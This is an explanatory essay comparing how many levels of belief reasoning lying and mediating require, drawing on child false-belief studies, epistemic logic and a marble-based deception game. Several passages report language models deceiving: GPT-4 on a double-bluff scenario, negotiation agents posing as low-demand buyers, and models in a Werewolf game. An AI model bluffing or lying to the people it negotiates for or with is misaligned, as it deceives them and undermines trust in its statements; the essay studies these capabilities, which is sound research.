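# How many levels of belief reasoning mediation and deception require

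## What are orders of belief attribution, and why compare lying with mediating?

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone sees a woman searching through her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. Such reasoning can nest. Her husband, who has the phone in his pocket, may think that she thinks it is in her purse, and an onlooker who works this out is reasoning about his belief about her belief. Psychologists call the depth of this nesting the order of the reasoning.

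Lying and mediating both seem to draw on this ability. A liar has to work out what someone else will come to believe. A mediator, meaning a third party who helps others agree but cannot impose terms, has to understand two people who are each guessing about the other. Mediating may therefore require deeper nesting than lying, depending on how one counts the levels and what "require" means.

### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

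Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard test of theory of mind in 1983. In the usual retelling, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes off to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard, and to give it for the right reason, the child has to distinguish Maxi's belief from the facts. Three-year-olds mostly answer that he will look in the drawer, and they do so too consistently to be guessing.

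Wimmer and Perner tested children on two stories of this kind. None of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) later pooled 178 studies in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. They estimated that children are as likely to be right as wrong at 44 months and perform clearly above chance from about their fourth birthday.

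Lying was part of the subject from the start. Wimmer and Perner's stories went on to say that the character with the false belief now wanted either to mislead a rival about the object or to help a friend find it. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this one right 85% of the time: he would send the friend to the place where he wrongly thought the object was, and the rival to the other place. (The rival, thanks to the mistake, ends up in the right spot.)

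Some researchers doubt that four-year-olds who pass the task understand false belief. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes experiments by Fabricius and colleagues that added a third box, one that never held the chocolate. Young children then split evenly between the box where Maxi left the chocolate and the irrelevant one. A child who reasons only "he didn't see, so he'll get it wrong" would choose this way, but would still answer correctly when there is just one wrong box. On this reading, children don't understand false belief until six or seven. Other researchers credit even infants with some grasp of it, though replications have gone badly. Most researchers still place this understanding in the preschool years.

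In 1985 Perner and Wimmer added a level of belief attribution. In their story, which Grueneisen et al. (2015) retell, John and Mary want to buy ice cream in the park. While Mary is at home getting money, the vendor tells John that he is moving somewhere else. Without John's knowledge, the vendor then tells Mary too. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for her ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary has heard about the move. To answer correctly, the child has to represent John's belief about Mary's belief.

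A wrong answer to this question leaves it unclear how the child went wrong, since the vendor's new location is both where he is and where Mary thinks he is. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, got round this with a story that has a different answer at every order. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box, and Murat sees her through the window, but she doesn't notice. Later their mother, alone in the room, moves it to the TV stand. Where does Ayla think Murat will look? A child who just reports the facts answers "the TV stand". A child who reports Murat's belief answers "the toy box". Only a child who works out what Ayla thinks Murat believes gets to the drawer. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct, and 65% of the wrong ones were the toy box. Most of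 these children were reasoning about a mind, then, but one level too shallowly. (Earlier results conflict on this: one preliminary study of children the same age found mostly TV-stand-type answers.)

Children usually pass second-order tasks between the ages of five and seven, one to three years after first-order tasks. Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, followed the same German children over several years. At four, about 40% passed each of two first-order false-belief tasks. At five and a half, 66% and 72% passed the first-order tasks, but only 35% passed a second-order task. At seven and a half, 65% passed the second-order task.

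How early a child passes also depends a good deal on which second-order story is used. Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025), in *Desires and beliefs*, cite a typical age of seven for the ice-cream story and five for a simplified one. When they gave both to the same Italian schoolchildren, the older group averaged 0.02 out of 1 on the ice-cream story and 0.46 on the simpler one.

Researchers disagree about why the extra level takes years to develop. One view is that children need a new insight, that a belief can be about another belief. The other is that they already have the concept but lack the processing power to apply it twice. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, tested 89 Turkish children and found that performance on a demanding working-memory task best predicted second-order success.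 This fits the processing view but doesn't rule out the other. Osterhaus and colleagues favour a combination of the two.

### How to count

The same paper on Turkish children sets out the counting rule that most developmental psychologists follow. If David thinks "there is a newspaper on the table", his thought is zero-order. The thought "Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table" is first-order, and "Jack believes that Jessica knows that there is a newspaper on the table" is second-order. David's own thinking is not counted. Desires and intentions count in the same way as beliefs and knowledge.

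The exemption covers only the outermost state, the one the thinker is in while thinking. A thinker's own beliefs or wishes do count when the thinker considers what someone else thinks about them. If a child who has told a lie wonders what her mother knows about what she, the child, knows, her reasoning is second-order, although only two people are involved.

Counting preferences as well as beliefs is a choice. People in a negotiation mostly hide what they would accept, so a rule that counted only beliefs would put many bargaining thoughts a level lower. Counting both also gives the same order to thoughts that are not equally hard. Preschoolers in Europe and North America understand that two people can want different things well before they understand that someone can believe something false. Bianco and colleagues found a similar difference one level up, where children did better with true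 beliefs than with false ones, and better with a wish to get something than with a wish to avoid it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's rival count, "orders of intentionality", is one higher because it includes the thinker's own state, as 林 (Hayashi) points out in a Japanese review that compares it with Perner and Wimmer's count. Van Duijn (2016), in *The lazy mindreader*, gives the example "Sam wanted to buy a stamp". On Dennett's scale, a reader who judges whether this is true is working at the second order, because the reader knows (one) what Sam wanted (two). Subtracting one converts Dennett's count to orders of attribution, so fifth-order intentionality is fourth-order attribution. Most intentionality studies are based on a 1998 test by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall, who started their count at zero, so their figures need no subtraction. The steep rise in errors that they reported at level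 5 appears as level 6 in most of the later literature.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

Suppose Ann wants to sell a bicycle and will accept 60 or more. Bob wants to buy it and will pay up to 100. Neither knows the other's limit. Carol, a friend of both, has offered to mediate.

Ann's 60 and Bob's 100 are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The prices from 60 to 100 make up the zone of agreement, where both do at least as well as with no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write this zone as the interval $[s, b]$, where $s$ is the seller's limit and $b$ the buyer's. At a price $p$, Ann gains $p - 60$ and Bob gains $100 - p$, so their gains always add up to 40. If Bob's limit were 50, there would be no zone, and the right outcome would be no sale. Ann and Bob cannot tell in advance whether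 a zone exists.

Each unit added to the price is a gain for Ann and a loss for Bob, so each has a reason to find out the other's limit and disguise their own. Carol doesn't care whether the bicycle goes for 65 or 95. She needs to find a price that both will accept, or learn that there isn't one. This is hard because the two people who could tell her have reasons to misstate their limits. If Ann tells her 85 and Bob tells her 75, their stated limits don't overlap, even though their real limits leave a zone 40 wide.

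In the counting just described, Carol's thought "Bob would pay 100" is a first-order attribution, and "Ann thinks Bob would pay 100" is second-order. "Ann would take 60, and Bob would pay 100" is still first-order, because it concerns two minds but doesn't attribute to either person a belief about the other's mind. The intuition that mediation must be deeper because it involves more people rests on confusing the number of minds with the number of nested levels.

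Adding people and adding levels also increase the number of possible mental states at different rates. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, calculate how many distinct mental states an onlooker would have to consider when reasoning to level $R$ about $A$ people who could each hold any of $L$ simple beliefs. The number is $AL(AL-L)^{R-1}$. For a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, that gives 4 possibilities at the first level, 8 at the second and 64 at the fifth. With a third player, there are 6 at the first level and 24 at the second. People can find an answer without considering every possibility, but the formula shows why it matters whether Carol's task adds people or levels.

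### What "requires" can mean

The claim that a task requires second-order reasoning can mean that nobody could succeed at it with lower-order reasoning, even in the easiest case. It can also mean that lower-order reasoning would not succeed reliably against someone who adapts, for example by checking a story or learning from being fooled. Or it can mean only that people use second-order reasoning for the task in practice. A task may require second-order reasoning in one of these senses but not in another.

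Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge imagine a boy who secretly eats some chocolates that his mother has told him to leave alone. When she comes back, he remarks that he doesn't like chocolate with nuts. To get away with it initially, he only needed her not to know what he had done, which involves first-order reasoning. To keep getting away with it in conversation, he also needed to see that she mustn't find out that *he* knows about the nuts. That takes second-order reasoning, which he didn't use.

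People may also reason more deeply than a task requires. Wilson and colleagues conclude from a range of economic games that players most often reason at one or two levels, while groups chosen for analytic skill, or paid well for success, have averaged as high as four or five. These findings don't establish how many levels the games required. The minimum for a task can be lower than its description suggests, because it depends on the effective order, the number of levels one has to keep apart.

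A fair comparison has to use the same meaning of "require" for both lying and mediating. If we compare the minimum belief reasoning needed to lie to a trusting stranger with what a skilled mediator does between two suspicious parties, mediation will seem to require more levels whether or not it does.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that mediation requires more levels of attribution than deception does, in the same sense of "requires", and that AI systems would therefore become good at mediating only after becoming good at deceiving. A leading indicator is a measurable skill that appears before the capability one wants warning of, and a lagging indicator is one that appears after it. If the hypothesis is right, skill at mediation is a lagging indicator of skill at deception, and a system that could settle Ann and Bob's sale would already be able to lie well.

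The idea that mediating takes more levels of belief reasoning than lying has some merit. A seller who hides a cracked bicycle frame only needs to keep one buyer ignorant of one fact. Carol, mediating between figures of 85 and 75, may have to work out why Ann would quote 85, and the reason may be that Ann thinks Bob can afford it. That is a second-order thought, which the seller didn't need. But this compares an easy lie with a hard mediation. If the buyer suspects a trick, or if both people tell Carol their real limits, the difference may shrink or reverse.

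The hypothesis also depends on skills that need more levels appearing later, which could be wrong even if the predicted level counts are right. Children do pass first-order tasks before second-order ones, but other results are less consistent. Changing only the story can shift the age at which children pass a second-order task by about two years. When Osterhaus and colleagues tested children at seven and a half, 76% passed a *third*-order false-belief story, while 65% passed the second-order one. The most likely reason is the format. The third-order story came with two yes-or-no questions about opposite statements, and a child who guessed could pass between a quarter and half of the time. If mediation needs one more level than deception, such differences between tests are big enough to hide or reverse the gap in when they appear.

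## How many levels of belief reasoning does a simple lie need?

An animal can mislead another without attributing any thought to it. When a cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, the owners raise the chick as their own, but the cuckoo needn't have any idea what they will believe. This is functional deception, which has the effect of deceit without the intention and takes zero levels of attribution. Natural selection produced this behaviour by favouring cuckoos whose eggs escaped notice.

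Learning can produce similar tricks within one lifetime. Suppose an adult always looks for a sweet under the cup that a child points to, and the child keeps the sweet if the adult gets it wrong. A child who happens to point to the empty cup, and gets a sweet, may do it again. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, describes a study in which something like this may have happened. Six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults passed a deception task, but four of those six couldn't correctly predict where their opponent would look. Six people is a very small sample, and the four may have understood more than they could put into an answer. Still, success at misleading someone is weak evidence of belief reasoning on its own.

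Many authors don't count camouflage and mimicry as lying. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, puts the word in quotation marks when he mentions the cuckoo. The usual definition of lying, which goes back to Augustine, is saying something you believe is false, intending someone else to believe it. The cuckoo has no such belief or intention. Klafka (2021), in *The development of lying in young children*, also distinguishes camouflage and mimicry from intentional lying.

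### The minimal lie

Suppose Ann knows her bicycle has a cracked frame, but tells Bob that the frame is sound. Bob trusts her and can't see the crack. Ann thinks the frame is cracked, which is a zero-order thought. She expects Bob to think it is sound if she says so, which is a first-order attribution because it involves one mental state of Bob's. She also wants him to think so, which is still first-order because her own wanting doesn't count. She doesn't need to consider what Bob thinks about *her* mind. The lie does depend on his taking her to be honest, but she can rely on that without thinking about it, just as she relies on his understanding English.

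Van Ditmarsch gives a formal version in dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements change what people believe. Let $p$ be "the frame is sound", and write $B_a p$ for "Ann believes $p$" and $B_b p$ for "Bob believes $p$". The precondition for Ann's lie is $B_a \neg p$, meaning that she believes $p$ is false. If Bob falls for the lie, $B_b p$ becomes true and $B_a \neg p$ stays true. Van Ditmarsch considers also requiring Ann to believe that Bob finds $p$ possible ($B_a \neg B_b \neg p$), but decides against it because people can lie without knowing whether the listener could believe them. He also leaves out the intention to deceive. His definition therefore requires only that Ann have a belief about a bicycle, so on this definition alone a lie would be zero-order. The intention to deceive makes it first-order, since Ann can't intend Bob to believe something without thinking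 about what he believes.

The logic also shows why one level is enough. Take two possible situations, one where the frame is sound and one where it is cracked. For each person, draw an arrow from each situation to every situation that the person would consider possible there. Ann can tell the two apart, so each of her arrows leads back to where it started. Bob can't, so his lead to both. When Ann says that the frame is sound, Bob drops every arrow to a situation in which she doesn't believe that. If $S$ is the set of situations, $R_b$ is the set of Bob's arrows and $[\![B_a p]\!]$ is the set of situations in which Ann believes $p$, the rule is

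$$R'_b = R_b \cap (S \times [\![B_a p]\!]), \qquad R'_a = R_a.$$

After the lie, Bob's remaining arrows all lead to the situation where the frame is sound. In that situation, Ann and Bob both believe it is sound, each believes that the other does, and so on without end. So Bob believes that Ann believes that he believes it, but this and all the higher-level beliefs follow from a single mistake. Ann only has to distinguish the situation she knows, where the frame is cracked, from the one Bob believes in, where it is sound and they both believe so, so the effective order is one.

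A simple lie still needs only one level when the listener is a little less trusting. Van Ditmarsch models three kinds of listener: one who believes everything, one who rejects whatever contradicts an existing belief, and one who gives up the old belief in favor of the new one. He illustrates extreme trust with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man with 300 dollars in the bank says he has 800, and the clerk blames her computer and pays him. To lie successfully to Bob if he rejects contradictions, Ann has to consider whether he has already noticed the crack, but she is still reasoning only about what he believes about the bicycle.

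### Does all speech need more levels?

An argument based on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice would give a higher count. Grice held that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend the listener to believe it by recognising that intention. On this view, when Ann says that the frame is sound, she intends Bob to recognise (one) that she intends (two) him to believe (three) that it is. If all speech works this way, every spoken lie requires at least this third-order attribution.

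Some logical definitions of lying lead to a milder version of the same problem. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, write the full effect of a successful lie as

$$\Box_a \neg\varphi \rightarrow [\Box_a \varphi]\,\Box_b \Box_a \varphi,$$

where $\Box_a$ means "Ann believes that" and the square brackets contain what she announces. If Ann believes that $\varphi$ is false and announces that she believes it, Bob comes to believe that she believes it. If Ann had to aim at this whole result, her aim would be second-order. The three logicians then simplify the schema to $\neg\varphi \rightarrow [\varphi]\,\Box_b\varphi$, in which a false announcement just leads Bob to believe it. They describe leaving out the speaker in this way as customary.

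Even if Grice is right, his argument can't separate lying from mediating, because mediators talk too. When Carol truthfully tells Ann that Bob is free on Saturday, she intends Ann to recognise her intention, just as Ann does with her own listener when she lies. A lie has the structure of an honest statement with one condition changed. In FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) points out that modelling a lie requires relaxing that condition. Relaxing it doesn't add another level of belief, so Grice's analysis adds as many levels to Carol's honest remark as to Ann's lie.

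Lying to a trusting listener takes only one level of belief reasoning, but that is still one more than telling the truth. When Carol speaks truthfully, what she believes, what Ann will believe and what Ann will think Carol believes are all the same, so Carol doesn't have to keep them apart. When she lies, she has to separate her own belief from the other two. If Ann trusts her, those two are still the same, so Carol doesn't have to separate them from each other.

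Grice's levels also probably don't involve the same ability as second-order tests. According to Klafka, toddlers already make recursive inferences about what others intend when they communicate. Children pass second-order false-belief tasks only years later. Arslan and colleagues list some uses of language that require second-order reasoning, such as irony, where the listener must see that the speaker doesn't want to be taken literally. But someone who makes a plain statement, true or false, does want to be taken literally.

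Some deception doesn't involve communication. Arslan and colleagues note that at around age four, children hiding a toy can choose to lay false tracks, reasoning that the seeker will think the toy is where the tracks lead. This works only if the seeker doesn't recognise the intention behind the tracks. If Gricean communication requires extra levels of belief reasoning, talking requires them whether or not the speaker is deceiving anyone.

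### Lies that deceive nobody

Some liars don't expect to deceive anyone. If Ann says that the frame is sound while she and Bob are both staring at the crack, she is telling a bald-faced lie. Philosophers disagree about whether this is lying, since on Augustine's definition a liar wants to be believed. It does meet van Ditmarsch's precondition, because Ann believes that what she says is false. She doesn't have to attribute a belief to anyone; she only has to know that the frame is cracked and say the opposite. She may have a subtle reason, such as not wanting to admit to the crack in front of a witness, but the lie doesn't require one. Since Ann isn't trying to create a false belief, she isn't deceiving Bob, so bald-faced lies don't show that deception is possible without attributing beliefs.

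Van Ditmarsch has a more polite example. Two people work together, and both know that a colleague is getting divorced. One of them, who knows that the other knows, raises the subject with "You may not know that X is having a divorce". The speaker believes this is false, and the listener certainly can't be wrong about whether he knew. As a claim about the listener's knowledge, it deceives nobody. But it may leave him thinking that the speaker doesn't know that he knows. If the speaker wants that, she is attempting a third-order deception, in ten ordinary words. (Van Ditmarsch wonders whether lies become more innocent the more beliefs one stacks up inside them.)

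### Lying about a fact and lying about a limit

The order of a lie therefore depends on what the lie is about. Ann will accept 60 for the bicycle. If she tells Bob that she won't go below 90, she wants him to think (one) that she wants at least 90 (two). This lie is second-order because the counting rule includes preferences. Her lie about the frame was first-order, although she tells Bob both lies for the same reason, to get more money from him.

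The logic allows for this because a lie can be about beliefs. Van Ditmarsch illustrates it with a riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, zero or higher, and know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. From Anne's point of view, Bill has either 1 or 3. If he had 1, he would know that she had 0 or 2, and he could rule out 0 because she would then have known his number. So Anne believes him and wrongly concludes that he has 1. Bill misleads her about his number by lying about what he knows. Ann does the same kind of thing to Bob when she misstates her limit to change his idea of which prices are possible.

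In negotiation, people would call Ann's 90 a bluff. Van Ditmarsch uses that word for asserting something one is unsure about, so in his sense Ann could bluff about a frame she had never inspected. But he assumes that people know their own beliefs, and if Ann knows her own limit just as well, her 90 is a lie.

A fair comparison with mediation has to use this kind of lie, because the lies that get in Carol's way are about limits. Comparing her with a seller who hides a crack makes mediation look deeper partly because preferences add a level and cracks don't. When both tasks concern preferences, the simplest lie is second-order, while Carol's simplest useful thought, "Bob would pay 100", is first-order. The lie is one level deeper, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. (Carol may need more than her simplest thought, of course.)

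Ann's lie about her limit takes one more level than Carol's thought about Bob's limit, whether or not limits count as mental states, as long as both limits are counted the same way. I think the extra level in Ann's lie, compared with the lie about the frame, does depend on the counting rule. Ann can treat her limit as a number attached to the bicycle, the lowest price at which a sale will happen, and want Bob to get that number wrong. Her lie then has an effective order of one, like the lie about the frame. But under the same rule, Carol's thought that "Bob would pay 100" attributes no mental state to anybody, so its order drops to zero.

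A seller can also deceive with zero-order reasoning. If she has noticed only that high quotes bring high offers, she can keep quoting high prices without thinking about the buyer's beliefs. This is functional deception, and to an observer it looks just like Ann's.

### Children's first lies

Children begin to lie at about two or two and a half, before they start to understand false beliefs. That is earlier than we would expect if a simple lie takes first-order reasoning. But some of these early untruths may not be attempts to deceive. A two-year-old who says "no" when asked whether she peeked at a toy may only mean that she wishes she hadn't. Klafka found that three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, lied selectively, treating a competitor differently from a friend.

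The best-known evidence that belief reasoning helps children lie is a training experiment by Ding and colleagues (2015), *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*. Each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child indicated, so the child could win only by lying. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children of about three who had told the truth in all ten rounds, losing the sweet each time. They randomly assigned these children to two groups, each of which had six training sessions, held every other day. One group practised reasoning about mental states. For example, they saw a pencil box that turned out not to contain pencils and had to say what someone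 else would expect to find in it. The control group did tasks about physical concepts.

Afterwards, the trained children lied in about six rounds out of ten and the control group in fewer than two, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reports in South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted more than a month. Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, this is good evidence that learning about minds makes children more likely to lie.

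The experiment doesn't establish Lombrozo's further conclusion that a basic theory of mind is a *prerequisite* for lying with words. Some children in the control group started lying too, even though the group's scores on theory-of-mind tasks didn't improve. The training also covered several mental-state concepts, and the researchers couldn't tell which part had worked, so it may not have been the part about false beliefs.

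Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, give a reason to think that children can lie before they can pass a false-belief task. They tested 97 Chinese children three times over about eight months with a similar hiding game. At 46 months the children lied in 4.55 rounds out of ten on average, but only 10% passed a false-belief task. For the average to be that high, at least 45 children must have lied at least once. Only about ten passed, so more than a third of the group lied without passing. At 54 months the children lied in 8.43 rounds on average, and 51% passed.

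Understanding that other people can want different things predicted which children would go on to lie more. Understanding that others may not know what you know nearly did, and false-belief understanding did not. All three involve attributing a mental state to one other person, so the result is consistent with a simple lie needing only first-order reasoning, though it suggests that children can manage with something easier than false-belief understanding. The result about desires is fragile because 91% of the children already understood at the first test that desires differ, so the prediction depends mainly on the nine or so who didn't.

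Another weakness of repeated games like this is that a child can learn to win them by trial and error. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes a study in which most children started out honest, discovered how to deceive within a few sessions, and then did so consistently. A few were still losing after ten days. Children with a better theory of mind learned faster, which suggests that they weren't only learning which gesture wins, though some children may have been.

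Failing to lie is also ambiguous evidence about belief reasoning. Three-year-olds typically fail when they have to point a robber to the wrong box, but *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* cites evidence that they may have trouble with the self-control needed to hold back the true answer. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) found that young preschoolers were better at planting false beliefs when cooperating than when competing, and saw the same pattern in adults. Most of these lying games are competitive, so they may make children look less capable than they are.

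Klafka's work with four-year-olds provides stronger evidence that children use first-order reasoning when they lie. The children adapted their lies depending on whether the listener was right, wrong or ignorant about the facts. A child who had only learned that pointing to the wrong box brings a reward would have no reason to do this.

Lies about preferences are a rough test of the second-order count, and children tell some of these early too. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which children as young as three told polite lies to an experimenter who had given them a disappointing present. A child who says "I like it" wants the giver to think the child likes it, which is second-order by the counting rule. Children that young almost never pass second-order tests. They may have learned the phrase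 as good manners, or may think only that the giver will be sad otherwise. Either way, the lie takes fewer levels of belief reasoning than its wording suggests, and the same may be true of Ann's 90.

Gao and colleagues also ran an experiment with 115 children aged 9 and 10, when children usually pass second-order tests. Eighty of them didn't lie about the disappointing present. After some of these 80 dropped out, half of the remaining 66 had four sessions on stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and jokes, including questions about what one character thought about another's thoughts. These children then told more polite lies than a control group did, but the effect had disappeared six months later. The two meta-analyses that Gao and colleagues cite found only small associations between theory of mind and lying. Children who can manage the levels of belief reasoning may still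 see no reason to lie, so the age at which a lie first appears is a poor measure of how many levels it needs.

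## How many levels does it take to deceive someone who suspects a lie?

Ann will take 60 for her bicycle but tells Bob that she won't go below 90, which is a second-order lie if he trusts her. But Bob has bought second-hand bicycles before. He thinks, "Ann wants me to think that she wants at least 90", which nests three mental states: her wish to persuade him, his own belief and her limit. If Ann foresees this, she has to think that Bob thinks it, and that makes four. (Treating her limit as a number attached to the bicycle takes one level off each of these counts.)

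Ann can manage with fewer levels by considering what Bob thinks she wants. "Bob thinks I want a high price" is only second-order, and from it she can infer that he will discount whatever she says. She might then claim 75 and mention a neighbour's offer. If she already knows from experience that Bob will believe 75 but not 90, she doesn't need even that thought. She can tell him the same lie she would tell a trusting buyer, with a smaller number. So suspicion adds levels when the liar has to work out the listener's doubts by reasoning, but may add none when she already knows them.

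### Double bluffs

A double bluffer tells the truth and expects the listener not to believe it. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, call this "sophisticated deception". *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) tests GPT-4 on an example. A burglar asks you which of two rooms contains a priceless painting, and a colleague has warned you that the burglar knows you plan to send him to the wrong one. You should name the room with the painting, so that he goes to the other.

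You want the burglar to think (one) that you want (two) him to think (three) that the painting is in the room you name. That is one level more than noticing that he thinks you want to keep the painting. But you may need fewer levels in practice, because the colleague's warning already provides most of the reasoning. Someone who concludes only that "he'll go to the room I don't name" gets the right answer without any nesting.

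A double bluff about her limit wouldn't help Ann. If she admitted that it was 60, a suspicious Bob would guess that she would really take 40. She gains only if he guesses too high, so if he subtracts 30 from whatever she says, she would do better to say 120.

Listeners also have trouble telling a double bluff from a bluff. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes older language models playing a party game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves. The experimenters added a Jester, whose goal is to be suspected. The models noticed that something was wrong but did not work out which players wanted to be suspected. They rated Jesters and werewolves about equally suspicious, at 0.65 to 0.81 on the game's scale, compared with 0.22 to 0.51 for ordinary players.

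### The marble game

Oey, Schachner and Vul, in *Designing good deception* (2019), built a game that measures how people weigh the size of a lie against the risk of getting caught. Two players see a box of red and blue marbles. One of them, the liar, secretly draws ten marbles, $k$ of them red, and reports a number $k^*$. (The liar is free to tell the truth.) The other, the detector, either accepts the report or rejects it as a lie. The scores are:

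| | Report is true | Report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | liar $k^*$, detector $10-k^*$ | liar $k^*$, detector $10-k^*$ |
| Detector rejects | liar $k^*$, detector $-k^*$ | liar $-k^*$, detector $k^*$ |

The researchers told players to win by as large a margin as possible, so only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose the liar draws 4 red marbles. If she reports 4 and the detector accepts, she ends up 2 points behind. If she reports 7, she ends up 4 ahead if he accepts and 14 behind if he doesn't. The lie beats an accepted truth only if he rejects it less than a third of the time.

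The detector's margin is $10-2k^*$ if he accepts. If he rejects, it is $2k^*$ when the report is false and $-2k^*$ when it is true. So he should reject when the chance of a lie is above $2.5/k^*$, which is 50% for a report of 5, 36% for 7 and 25% for 10.

Each player thus needs an estimate of what the other will do. Write $P(k)$ for the chance of drawing $k$ red marbles, $P_L(k^* \mid k)$ for the chance that a liar who drew $k$ reports $k^*$, and $P_D(r \mid k^*)$ for the chance that the detector gives response $r$, accepting or rejecting. The detector's belief that a report is true is

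$$P(\text{true} \mid k^*) = \frac{P(k^*)\,P_L(k^* \mid k^*)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P_L(k^* \mid k)}.$$

In words, he considers every draw that could have led to this report and asks how much of the total probability belongs to the honest case. He then works out the expected value of each response, where $T$ is whether the report is true and $u_D$ is his payoff:

$$EV_D[r \mid k^*] = \sum_T u_D(r; k^*, T)\,P(T \mid k^*).$$

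The liar does the same for each number she could report, weighting her payoff $u_L$ by how likely the detector is to accept or reject it:

$$EV_L[k^* \mid k] = \sum_r u_L(k^*; r, k)\,P_D(r \mid k^*).$$

Both players choose somewhat noisily, picking each option $A$ with probability $P(A) \propto \exp(\alpha\,EV[A])$. They pick the best option more reliably when $\alpha$ is larger.

The detector's formula contains $P_L$ and the liar's contains $P_D$, so each calculation depends on the other and the reasoning could go on forever. To stop it, each time the liar simulates the detector, the model gives her a fixed probability of simply assuming that he rejects at a constant rate.

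Oey and colleagues compared this recursive model with two others. A player with *no theory of mind* ignores the opponent's reasoning. As a liar, it picks any number above the truth, or goes straight to 10. As a detector, it rejects any statistically unusual report, including very low ones, although nobody would gain by falsely reporting only one red marble. An *oracle* knows exactly how its opponent behaves and chooses the best response.

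The oracle and the recursive model make similar predictions. In both, players report about 5 after a poor draw and tell the truth after a good one, and detectors reject more often as the reported number rises.

### What people did

In the first experiment, 193 students each played 40 rounds against a computer that followed fixed rules, switching roles each round. Half the marbles in the box were red. The students inflated their reports when they had drawn fewer than five red marbles and otherwise mostly reported close to the true number. As detectors, they rejected high reports more often than low ones. These results count against the model with no theory of mind, but they don't distinguish between the other two. The students saw the outcome of every round, so they could have learned the computer's rules and ended up playing like the oracle.

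The second experiment removed this feedback. The researchers recruited 86 students and kept 71 after attention checks. Different groups saw boxes with 20%, 50% or 80% red marbles. The number of red marbles drawn at which students stopped inflating their reports rose with the percentage in the box, from about 3 to 5 to 7. The report they rejected half the time also rose, from 5.2 to 7.3 to 8.8. The students can't simply have memorised the computer's responses, because they never saw them after the practice rounds. This is still only indirect evidence of recursion, since a liar who considered only which number would look normal for that box would shift in the same way.

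### Knowing the target instead

According to Oey and colleagues, the oracle needs only first-order inference. It doesn't need to consider what the detector thinks the liar will do, because it already has the result of that thinking, which is how often the detector rejects each number. Even one level may be more than is needed, since Ann could work from a list of the prices at which Bob has walked away, like the seller who has noticed only that high quotes bring high offers.

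Learned knowledge of a target can therefore replace recursion and produce lies that work about as well. A seller who has haggled with Bob for years may fool him more often than a stranger who reasons three levels deep. But her knowledge transfers less well than recursion, because it won't help with the next buyer and goes out of date when Bob changes his habits.

Some language models seem to bluff when it could help them, but not more often when it would help more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes simulated supply-chain deals in which buyers with high demand could gain by posing as buyers with low demand. On average they did this in 13.8% of their turns, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand really was low (another language model classified the turns). The most capable group of models posed most often. In theory, posing should help impatient buyers more, because a seller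 who knows that demand is high can extract more from an impatient buyer than from a patient one, but the models didn't adjust for this.

### Fitting the lie to the listener

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, improved on the marble game in several ways. They set the penalty for a caught lie at a flat 5 points, because under the old rules a detector who caught someone lying about a very low number did worse than if he had accepted the lie. They also changed how the recursion ends. The liar now assigns a probability to each of several depths at which her opponent may reason, and chooses the best response to that mixture.

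The first experiment had 212 participants, who believed they were playing against a person. When red marbles earned the liar points and she had drawn five of them, her average lie was 4.8 with the 20% box, 5.5 with the 50% box and 6.3 with the 80% box. The average can fall below five because it includes every false report, even accidental ones. Detectors considered the liar's motives too. With the 50% box, the report they were most willing to accept was 3.6 red marbles when the liar wanted red and 6.6 when she wanted blue. Detectors' scores didn't improve over 100 rounds and liars' scores barely did, so the players probably weren't learning their opponent's habits.

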